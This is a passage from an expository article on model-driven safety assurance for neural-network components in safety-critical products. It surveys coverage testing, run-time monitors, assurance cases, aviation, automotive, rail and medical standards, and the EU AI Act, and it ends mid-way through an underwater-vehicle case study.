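# Model-driven safety assurance for deep-learning components in aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices

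## Background: engineering models, safety arguments and neural networks

In model-driven engineering, engineers work mainly on structured, machine-readable models and derive code, analyses and reports from them. The approach appeals to makers of aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices, who must make their products safe and also demonstrate that they are. Neural networks pose a difficulty because nobody writes down in advance how a network will compute its answers. Engineers can still model the network's task, its operating conditions, the components that catch its errors, and the argument that the whole product is safe enough.

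### Deep-learning components

A neural network is a function that turns numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into other numbers, such as the position of a pedestrian. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. A network with many layers is "deep". Engineers do not choose the weights; a training program adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. A deep-learning component is the part of a product whose function such a network performs. (Machine-learning engineers often call the trained network itself a "model". In model-driven engineering the word means a description of the system, never the network.)

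For ordinary software, engineers derive safety requirements from hazards, programmers write code for each requirement, reviewers read that code, and testers run it until every line and branch has executed at least once. This process depends on readable code. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reviews the research on verifying deep-learning components and reports on a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts. It notes that a network may hold hundreds of millions of weights, and concludes that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing, both required by the car industry's main safety standard, do not apply to such a network. No single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect children", and the network's code is a short program that multiplies and adds, much the same whether the network recognises pedestrians or handwritten digits.

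Code coverage is therefore easy to reach. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly picked inputs executed every line of the Python code for each of fifteen networks, whose tasks ranged from digit recognition to steering and malware detection. The paper proposes measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The same ten inputs covered at most about a third of the neurons, and under 4% in the driving networks and the large image classifiers.

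Later work has cast doubt on the replacement. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), two inputs were enough for 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, because most inputs activate most neurons. The earlier result probably differs because each tester sets the threshold. More elaborate measures don't clearly identify better tests either. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment with a measure borrowed from a strict coverage rule for conventional code. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, coverage correlated negatively (−0.54) with the share of adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network. Test sets with higher coverage therefore tended to contain fewer of the inputs that expose errors.

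Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading criterion from 2023 that measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread. They showed that adding tests can lower its value. Two tests that give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10 yield a variance of 100, but adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The inventors' remedy is to count only tests that raise the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the paper's experiments. The criterion also has no maximum, so testers have no target value at which to stop. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the more basic objection that high coverage may only show that the test images share the biases of the training images.

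Developers of conventional software can at least aim for code with no faults. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider this aim unrealistic for neural networks because their failures are too easy to find. If a network will sometimes err, part of the system's safety has to come from outside the network.

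### Measures around the network

In an invented example, a driverless shuttle carries visitors across the grounds of a hospital at no more than 10 km/h. A camera at the front sends images to a neural network that marks the people in them. The main hazard is that the shuttle hits a person, and the corresponding requirement is that it stops before reaching anyone standing in its path.

The engineers first define the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions they design it for. The shuttle may drive only on the hospital's paved paths, in daylight, without snow, at up to 10 km/h. An ODD reduces the variety of situations the network has to handle, as long as a person or a system keeps the shuttle within it.

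They then add a run-time monitor, a component that observes the system in operation and triggers a fallback when a condition no longer holds. The shuttle's monitor measures the brightness and sharpness of each image and applies the brakes if either stays below a limit for half a second. It needs only a few dozen lines of ordinary code, which reviewers can read. But it cannot check whether the network's output is correct. If the network overlooks a person in a bright, sharp image, both measurements are normal and the shuttle keeps driving.

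A contract connects a component to the rest of the system by pairing an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component. For the shuttle's brakes, the assumption might be that the shuttle moves at no more than 10 km/h (2.8 m/s), that the surface allows a deceleration of 2 m/s², and that braking begins no later than half a second after a standing person comes within 10 metres. The guarantee is then that the shuttle stops short of the person. At its top speed, the shuttle rolls 1.4 metres in the first half second and another 1.9 metres while braking, 3.3 metres in all. The assumption does not cover someone who steps out from behind a parked van two metres ahead. Two contracts fit when the guarantee of one component implies the assumption of the next. Here, the brakes' assumption depends on the network's guarantee that it reports the person in time.

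### Model-driven engineering

Many engineers record all this in text documents and drawings. In the 1980s, tool makers promoted computer-aided software engineering, in which developers drew their designs on screen. Schmidt (2006) recounts that most of those diagrams had no direct connection to the code, so they no longer matched it as work went on, and developers stopped trusting them. He describes model-driven engineering as a way to provide that connection by combining modelling languages made for a particular field with programs that analyse models and generate code or other documents from them.

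A model in this sense is a machine-readable description of one aspect of a system, such as its parts, its requirements or its timing. The metamodel defines which kinds of element and link a model may contain, as a grammar defines which sentences a language allows. Rädler, Berardinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging MDE and AI*, separate this abstract definition from the concrete syntax, the boxes or words that users edit. A language whose metamodel uses the concepts of one field is a domain-specific language. A minimal one for the shuttle might have five kinds of element (hazard, requirement, component, test result, network version) and a few links: a requirement *addresses* a hazard, a component *satisfies* a requirement, and a test result *verifies* a requirement and *belongs to* a network version. An engineer who tried to link a test result directly to a hazard would get an error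 message.

A model transformation is a program that takes a model as input and produces either another model (a model-to-model transformation) or text such as code or a report (a model-to-text transformation). As *Code Generation for Machine Learning using Model-Driven Engineering and SysML* (2023) explains, developers write the transformation against the metamodel, so it works for every model in the language. A transformation could generate the code that enforces the monitor's two limits, and if a limit later changed in the model, rerunning the transformation would update the code.

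Engineers can query the engineering model to list every requirement without a test result, or every test result that belongs to an older version of the network. Finding these outdated results is important because engineers retrain networks often, and each retraining may change any behaviour.

SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, is one of two languages that recur in this field. It describes the requirements, structure and behaviour of systems that may combine hardware, software and people. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium for modelling standards, adopted version 1 in 2007 as an extension of UML, a language for software design. In *Systems Modeling Language (SysML)*, OMG expects version 1 to remain in use for several more years. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, describes version 1 as comparatively ambiguous.

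SysML version 2, which the OMG adopted in 2025, is built on its own formal core language. It has a complete textual notation as well as diagrams (Zhang, Li and Yue, *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2*, 2026), and a standard interface through which other tools can query and update a model (OMG, *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification*, 2025).

AADL, the Architecture Analysis & Design Language, is narrower. SAE's *AS5506 Architecture Analysis & Design Language (AADL)* (2004) defines it for embedded real-time systems, and it covers both the software and the processors, buses and memory that run that software. HAMR's *AADL Concepts in SysMLv2* lists fourteen categories of component. Every component belongs to one of them and has properties such as a period and a deadline. The shuttle's camera would be a "device", and the program that runs the network would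 be a "thread".

Most work that combines modelling with machine learning has not aimed at safety assurance. Rädler and colleagues screened 1,335 publications and kept 18 that offered a modelling language for AI. These concentrated on describing and training the learning algorithm and gave less attention to preparing data. They rarely covered the early phase in which people from different disciplines agree on requirements, which is when safety work starts.

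### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Design models alone do not provide this argument. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, defines GSN, the most common diagram language for such arguments. GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s.

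GSN has six main elements. A goal states a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution refers to a piece of evidence. Context fixes the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement that the authors deliberately leave without support, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. Two kinds of arrow connect them, "supported by" and "in context of". Written as an outline, the shuttle's argument might begin like this:

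- Goal 1: The shuttle is acceptably safe for people on the hospital grounds. *Context:* the operational design domain.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard on the list. *Assumption:* the list contains all credible hazards.
    - Goal 2: The shuttle stops before it reaches a person standing on its path.
      - Goal 3: The network reports people in time. *Solution:* results on 3,000 test images, with no person missed.
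      - Goal 4: The shuttle stops in time after a report. *Solution:* the braking calculation.
      - Goal 5: The shuttle brakes when images are too dark or blurred. *Solution:* the log of the monitor tests.

Each line refers to something in the system model, so a program can check part of the argument against the model. SCSC separates checks of form, which tools can partly automate, from criticism of the content, which requires knowledge of the field. The table applies that division to the shuttle.

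| Link | A tool can check that | A person must judge whether |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to requirement | every hazard has a requirement | meeting the requirement removes the danger, and the hazard list is complete |
| Requirement to component | some component carries the requirement | the component is capable of meeting it |
| Requirement to test result | a passing result exists for the current network version | the test images resemble the hospital grounds |
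| Monitor to its code | the limits in the code equal those in the model | darkness and blur are the conditions in which the network fails |
| Goal to supporting goals | the argument has no loops and every branch ends in evidence | the supporting goals together are enough |

Arguments of this kind are inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. A reviewer can therefore accept every premise and still weaken the inference by adding one fact. For example, if the photographer took all 3,000 test images in July, the test result and all the links to it remain valid, but the result gives little support to a claim about people in dark winter coats. A query would find this gap only if somebody had thought to record the season of each image and require images from several seasons.

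GSN opens an argument to challenge but, as SCSC stresses, does not make it true. The international standard for assurance cases sets terms and a top-level structure but, according to iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), no requirement on the quality of the content. Automation also brings risks. In 2007 the software engineering researcher Heimdahl warned that reliance on tools rather than people "introduces new and poorly understood sources of problems" (quoted in de la Vara, Ruiz and Espinoza, *Recent Advances towards the Industrial Application of Model-Driven Engineering*). One such source is a faulty query that wrongly reports no gaps.

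### Five kinds of guarantee

The word "assured" can cover very different achievements. Five kinds of guarantee occur around deep-learning components, and each leaves something else open.

*Complete traceability* means that recorded links connect every hazard to requirements, design elements, data and test results. A tool can verify this with certainty because the check uses only the contents of the model. The check does not show whether the linked items are adequate, and it cannot detect a hazard that nobody entered.

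*Proof about the architecture under stated assumptions* shows that if each component meets its contract, the components together satisfy a requirement. The braking calculation is a small example; for larger systems, engineers use programs that search all possible combinations of component states. Unlike testing, the proof covers every case that meets the assumptions. But one assumption is usually about the network, and the proof does not reduce the doubt about that assumption. The real brakes, road and software may also differ from the model.

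*Proof or exhaustive check of the network* addresses that doubt directly. If a network took three inputs with a hundred possible values each, a computer could run all million combinations. Camera images have far too many possible combinations for this, so researchers prove narrower properties, most often local robustness: for a given image x and a small bound ε, the network N gives the same output for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε, or N(x′) = N(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Bensalem and colleagues note that the available methods can handle only limited numbers of neurons or of changed pixels. Even a successful proof doesn't cover images that resemble none of the chosen ones, and N(x) may itself be wrong. A full proof would need a formal definition of "person" in terms of pixels, which no one has.

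*Statistical performance* gives up certainty for a measured error rate. Bensalem and colleagues define the quantity of interest as

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, f(x) is the correct answer, p(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation, and the bracket counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. G is the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen demand. They split it into three parts. One is the distance between the trained network and the best network of the same design, and better training reduces it. Another is the distance between that best network and the best possible classifier, which a better design reduces. The last comes from ambiguity in the task, as when two people disagree about whether a blurred shape is a pedestrian, and training cannot remove it.

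Testers estimate G from a sample. If the shuttle's network misses nobody in n independent images of people, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 3,000 images, that is about one in a thousand. To support a limit of one in a million, the testers would need about three million images without a miss. The calculation holds only if the images are an independent, random sample of what the shuttle will meet. Successive video frames are not independent, and the July photographs are not a random sample of the year. The limit is also a rate per image, whereas the hospital cares about encounters with people. Bensalem and colleagues nonetheless regard statistical guarantees as the realistic aim, and propose to extend them from the network to the whole system.

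*Conformity with a process* means that the developers followed prescribed steps, such as independent reviews, control of data versions and qualification of tools, and kept records to prove it. An auditor can verify this without understanding the network, and a disciplined process catches mistakes. But these records are direct evidence only of how the work was done, so SCSC classes them as "indirect" support for a claim about a product, and adds that reviewers often find such arguments unconvincing on their own. The shuttle's developers could complete every prescribed step and still have no training images of a person in a wheelchair.

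## What the rules ask of a deep-learning component

Regulators of aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices mostly require manufacturers to follow a process, and they require more evidence where a failure could do more harm. A law states the aim, such as a device that is safe for patients. Guidance from the regulator explains what its staff expect to see, and standards written by committees of industry experts supply the technical detail. A manufacturer can usually depart from a standard, but then has to convince the regulator in another way. Most of the standards now in use predate any serious plan to put a neural network in these products. Documents specific to machine learning are arriving unevenly, and several were still drafts in late 2026.

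### Aircraft software

Before anyone writes software for an aircraft, safety engineers work out what would happen if each function failed. Their answer determines the software's design assurance level (DAL). DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA (ED-12C in Europe), lists the objectives developers must meet at each level.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
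|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, normally with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No target |
| E | None | 0 | No target |

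Aviation rules set a maximum failure rate for whole aircraft functions, but the software standard, DO-178C, sets none for software. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for flight control as one failure in a billion hours. To confirm that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. DO-178C therefore relies on disciplined development. Levy and Perl present aviation as an example for AI regulation because the EU AI Act and the other major frameworks never state acceptable risk as a number. The comparison is fair for the aircraft function but less so for its software, where the evidence is mostly about how people developed it.

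Neural networks fit this scheme badly, because nobody can trace their weights to requirements and structural coverage reveals little about them. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, written by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer at two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, adds that the computers that train a network differ from the small processors that run it in flight, which can subtly change its outputs.

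DO-331, the model-based supplement to DO-178C, covers two kinds of model. Specification models express what the software must do. Design models describe its internal structure and can be the source for generated code. Developers must check both kinds against requirements that come from outside the model. They may use simulation of the model as verification evidence, and they must find any part of a design model that the requirements-based tests never exercise. A design model would suit a monitor like the hospital shuttle's, with its two limits and half-second delay, but not the weights of a network, since no engineer derived them from a requirement. DO-331 therefore helps mainly with the components around the network.

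### Qualifying the tools

Model-driven engineering uses tools for work that people would otherwise do, so a faulty tool can damage the evidence as well as the product. DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, applies when a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output separately. It defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5.

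A code generator can insert an error into the aircraft's software, so it must be qualified to TQL-1 for DAL A software and TQL-4 for DAL D. A checking tool can miss an error but not insert one. It normally needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 for DAL A or B software if developers also use its result to skip other work. A program that generates monitor code from a system model would count as a code generator, and a query that lists requirements without test results would count as a checking tool. Developers can avoid qualifying a tool by reviewing all its output themselves, but they then lose much of the time it saves.

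The program that trains a network is also a tool. Under the European guidance that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, developers must identify the training hardware and software. They must also qualify both if they want to argue that the training process itself reliably produces a safe network. The regulator prefers developers to rely on that argument as little as possible and to verify the finished, frozen network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, it proposed that a tool may go without qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

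Other industries have different rules for software tools. For cars, ISO 26262 bases a tool's confidence level on whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and on how likely developers are to notice the malfunction. The rail standards put text editors, testing tools and code generators in three separate classes. Medical device makers must validate software for its intended use if it affects the quality of the product.

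### Learning assurance for aircraft

EASA's answer to the gaps in DO-178C is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting network must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and tolerate small disturbances. Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, in which they go down one side from requirements to code and up the other through matching stages of testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The added work runs roughly as follows:

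1. Engineers derive requirements for the deep-learning component from those of the system, including the conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect and label data, set quality requirements for it, and check the data against them.
3. They choose performance measures, train the network and test it on independent data. They must also give a quantified bound on how much worse it may perform on new inputs.
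4. They convert the trained network into the form that will run on the aircraft, and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
5. They test the converted network on its target hardware and then as part of the system.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers must be able to trace each network version back through its training runs to the raw data. A system model can easily store these links, but the bound in step 3 is a harder requirement. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment, and others not at all.

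The same paper warns that the car industry and EASA use "ODD" differently. In the car industry, the ODD describes the conditions for the whole driving system. EASA calls those conditions the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the deep-learning component. The component's ODD may be wider than the system's domain in some respects, because a network trained slightly beyond the limits tends to perform better near them. Engineers who copied a car maker's metamodel into an aircraft project could therefore attach correct limits to the wrong element. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) combines EASA's process with model-based systems engineering, and its trial on a collision-avoidance network produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same task.

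EASA also classifies applications by how work is divided between people and AI. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention. This scale is separate from the DAL, so an AI assistant can still have a demanding DAL if its bad advice would be dangerous. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that learned offline from labelled examples, and none at DAL A or B. Developers also may not assume a lower DAL for a network merely because it is one part of a larger system. That restriction affects architectural mitigation, in which independent components catch a network's failures and so justify less rigour for the network.

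None of this was final in late 2026. EASA published Issue 2 of its guidance, the *AI Concept Paper*, in March 2024 and proposed Issue 3 in June 2026, adding Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI. EASA (2026) accepted comments on Issue 3 until 12 August. In November 2025, EASA had also formally proposed detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07, which it describes as its response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period for NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would follow. Until the specifications are final, EASA handles individual applications through special conditions based on the concept papers.

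The industry's own standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), is also late. It comes from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

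The August 2025 draft covers networks that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in service. It applies only up to DAL C, so developers cannot use it if the safety assessment assigns a higher level. A published compliance analysis for a runway-sign reader is also at DAL C. The draft's main new concept is the "machine learning constituent", which groups one or more networks with the data processing they need to run. The constituent may contain several hardware and software items or form part of a single one. Its boundary is where ordinary system development hands over to the learning process, and engineers could represent the constituent as an element of a system model.

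The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to start with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the first notable one, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. They then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", the document the FAA uses for novel cases. Collins and the FAA chose a DAL D function to keep the risk low. This choice also avoided the coverage problem, because DO-178C has no coverage target at that level, so the case is little guide to how a more critical network could satisfy the rules.

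### Road vehicles

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover most of the requirements for cars. ISO 26262 (2018) deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and grades the required rigour by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Many dangerous network errors involve no such malfunction. A network can overlook a pedestrian in a sharp, bright image even when every part is working as designed.

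ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses such cases. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun or an unusual coat, and improve or restrict the function until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) extends both standards to AI, covering safety requirements for AI components, dataset quality, monitoring in operation and the assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

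ISO 26262 encourages modelling, and it highly recommends semi-formal notations such as SysML for the software architecture at ASIL C and D. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (Nolte and Maurer, 2025) compares ISO 26262 with ISO 21448 and finds that they differ on traceability. ISO 26262 requires links from safety requirements to the hardware and software architecture. ISO 21448, which deals with more of a network's typical errors, calls traceability "desirable" but sets no specific requirement.

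### From a standard to a modelling language

Nolte and Maurer also built a SysML profile, which adds the vocabulary of one field to the general language. They began with the documents that the car standards require at the start of a project. In ISO 26262, this document is the "item definition", which covers legal requirements, the capabilities of brakes and other actuators, assumptions about the vehicle's behaviour, performance requirements, interfaces, and the division of functions among parts. The equivalent in ISO 21448 overlaps heavily with it and adds a first ODD and performance targets for components such as sensors. Nolte and Maurer matched these contents to the steps of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the general standard for systems engineering, which requires traceability records for every process it defines.

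They next organised the concepts in an ontology, a structured vocabulary that names the relations between them. A pedestrian and the automated car (the "ego vehicle") are both traffic participants, which are a kind of agent, and agents can perform behaviour in a scenario. A scenario is a sequence of scenes. Every scene contains entities, which the ontology sorts into layers such as the road, the traffic infrastructure, movable objects and the environment.

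The profile turns selected concepts into stereotypes, the labels SysML uses to distinguish kinds of element. «Ego» and «Pedestrian» are specialised forms of SysML's general «Block», and a trace link connects each stereotype to its concept in the ontology. The profile makes these distinctions part of the language itself. If Nolte and Maurer had offered a library of ready-made blocks instead, "vehicle" would be only the name of a template, and both the template and any car based on it would remain plain blocks.

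Their example resembles the situation that the shuttle's braking contract does not cover. A car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. One diagram lists the car, the parked vehicles, the pedestrian, the lanes and the lane markings. Another shows the order of events, in which the pedestrian emerges and the car perceives a person. The safety analysis links an undetected, hidden person (the triggering condition) to a late stop (the hazardous behaviour), a collision (the hazardous event) and physical harm. It also links the harm to physical wellbeing, the stakeholder value that the collision violates.

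With such typed links, a tool could list every hazardous scenario that lacks a triggering condition, or every harm with no affected stakeholder. It could also show when two teams use different concepts for the same thing. Nolte and Maurer acknowledge that models support consistency but cannot guarantee completeness. They also describe drawing the models by hand as tedious for people without modelling experience.

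The paper demonstrates the profile on this one scenario and does not measure any benefit over ordinary SysML. The diagrams represent perception only as a message that a person is present. To trace that message to a network version, its training data and its miss rate, a car maker would have to add those elements to the language.

### Railways

Rail developers in Europe work with standards from the committee CENELEC. EN 50126 describes the safety process over a system's whole life, and EN 50129 requires a safety case with a prescribed structure for electronic signalling systems. In 2023, CENELEC merged EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains, into EN 50716.

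The railway software standards contain tables that recommend or discourage techniques for each safety integrity level, up to level 4. They recommend modelling and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a design, so a developer can present a formal model as direct evidence. At the higher levels, EN 50128 advises against using artificial intelligence to let software correct its own faults. That entry predates deep learning and gives no method for approving a network that detects people on the track.

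### Medical devices

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires devices to be safe and to perform as intended, and leaves the technical means to standards. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) describes how the main standards work together for software. Under ISO 14971, which covers risk management, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risks, evaluates the remaining risk, and monitors the device after it goes on sale. Under IEC 62304, which covers the software life cycle, developers turn user needs into system requirements, then into increasingly detailed software requirements, and divide the software into items and finally units. They must keep the inputs and outputs of each stage traceable.

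A system model can record this chain directly, although IEC 62304 prescribes no notation and a model counts for no more under it than a well-kept document. But a network's risks may not be visible in the code. Granlund and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool that was trained mostly on data from one demographic group and performs worse in a more varied population. They also note that the established process assumes a fairly stable risk profile, which a system that keeps learning in use would not have.

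The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers predetermined change control plans as a partial solution for updates. Congress created the legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Such a plan suits a model-driven record because every retrained version needs new results for the tests listed in the plan.

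### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across industries. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, control of data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, and sufficient accuracy and robustness. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and education. The new date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The later date applies to medical devices. For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act's requirements instead reach manufacturers through the law of each sector, as with EASA's proposed specifications.

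The delay came partly because companies lacked standards explaining how to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The first standard arrived only in late 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the European Commission has officially recognised EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality-management article, but not the articles on data or accuracy.

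### Conflicting demands on an inspection network

Factories that make pacemakers, heart valves and other Class III devices, the highest-risk category, rely heavily on visual inspection. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) examine what would happen if a network took over this work from people. Although the network would be in the factory rather than in the patient's device, they assume that the AI Act would treat it as high-risk, because a missed defect could cause serious harm. They acknowledge that this is an inference and that no text yet mentions such inspections. Their analysis covers only "locked" networks, which do not change after approval. The dates they give predate the 2026 postponement, but the differences they describe between the two sets of rules do not depend on those dates.

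| Subject | MDR and FDA rules | AI Act and related standards |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of risk | Harm from the product | Wider risks to the organisation |
| Training images | No duty to keep the raw images | Standards imply that the manufacturer must keep them |
| Representative data | Statistical sampling covers it indirectly | Manufacturer must examine data for bias and balance |
| Locked network in use | Usually no new validation unless a problem appears | Regular reviews and checks for changes in the input data |
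| Explanation of outputs | No explicit duty to explain a network's internal logic | Standards recommend explanation tools |

Most of these are extra duties rather than contradictions, since a manufacturer can satisfy both columns by doing and storing more. The extra work and storage can still be a serious burden. Manufacturers may keep validation records for 70 years or more to match patients' lifetimes, and high-resolution images from thousands of inspection points would take up far more space than those records.

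The row on explanations comes closest to a real conflict. Zanon Diaz and colleagues expect inspectors to treat the recommended explanation tools, such as maps of the pixels that most influence a decision, as mandatory for high-risk uses. The results of these tools are subjective and hard to reproduce. Medical manufacturers must validate the software their quality decisions depend on, but there is little agreement on how to validate these tools. Zanon Diaz and colleagues propose controlling and recording the data, the labelling and each network version instead, much as factories already control processes whose inner workings they cannot observe.

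Both sets of rules accept the same statistical test, though it takes more data than it first appears. For a required detection rate R and confidence C, the number of tests without a miss is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

This is the calculation that gave the upper limit on the shuttle network's miss rate, solved for the number of tests. With the typical values for a high-risk inspection, C = 95% and R = 99%, n comes to 299 defective parts. In industry practice, defective parts make up a quarter to a half of the sample, so the whole test needs about 600 to 1,200 parts. If one part in 10,000 had the defect, the factory would have to make about three million parts to collect 299 natural examples. Manufacturers may use artificial defects when real ones are scarce, but the result then depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

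Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend a trial period before formal validation. The network runs on the production line for two or three months with its outputs hidden, while people continue to inspect every part. Engineers then compare the network's decisions with the inspectors'. After approval, the factory would keep all images of defects but only a random sample of the others, and would monitor the network's internal features for signs that the incoming images are changing.

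## An underwater vehicle built in one modelling environment

The ALC Toolchain is a modelling environment for vehicles that contain neural networks. Engineers use it to design the vehicle, generate training data, train and test the networks, and write the safety case, all in one linked set of models. Gabor Karsai's group at Vanderbilt University developed it with funding from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that also supported a demonstration of aircraft taxiing. The project received $7.4 million and ran from April 2018 to April 2022, according to Vanderbilt's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*.

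The group's main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seafloor. The rules for aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices do not apply to it, but the group had similar demands in mind. *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) cites DO-178C as an example of the documentation requirements that safety-critical developers must meet. They argue that keeping such records by hand is too slow and error-prone, especially when the records must include large sets of training data.

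### From block diagram to trained network

The engineers began with a library of 27 message types and a library of 21 components. They connected copies of the components in block diagrams that use a subset of SysML. Any change to a component in the library also changes its copies. In the vehicle's controller, a path planner chooses a heading, a conventional control algorithm steers towards it, and two small components translate the result into commands for the propeller and the fins. The toolchain generates the files that start and connect these components, but in 2019 engineers still had to write all the code for what each component does.

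A component in the diagram can have several alternative implementations. The path planner has three:

- A conventional algorithm reads the pipe's exact position from the simulator. No real vehicle would have this information.
- A neural network chooses the heading from camera images.
- A simple program follows a fixed list of waypoints.

An "assembly model" selects one implementation for each component, which made it easy to use the conventional algorithm to generate training data for the network. The algorithm steered the simulated vehicle while the toolchain recorded camera images and the correct headings. The network then learned to produce the same headings from the images alone.

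To collect this data, the engineers wrote an experiment model, which combines an assembly with a simulated environment and a mission. They extended it with a campaign, which lists several values for some settings and runs every combination. Six pipe shapes, each normal and mirrored, with and without random disturbances to the vehicle's path, gave 24 runs. Without the disturbances, the vehicle would always keep to the ideal path and never record what the pipe looks like from a bad position, so the network could not learn to recover from one.

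The engineers trained three existing network designs on 80% of the recorded data and tested them on the remaining 20%. They then let each network steer the vehicle along a new pipe with two bends, 60° to the left and 30° to the right. The heading error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the network's heading and the conventional algorithm's.

| Network | Size | Mean squared error on the 20% test data | Heading error on the new pipe |
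|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 3.0 MB | 0.0018 | 0.44° |
| Rausch-Net | 308.3 MB | 0.0020 | 0.59° |
| CaffeNet | 535.1 MB | 0.0453 | 3.64° |

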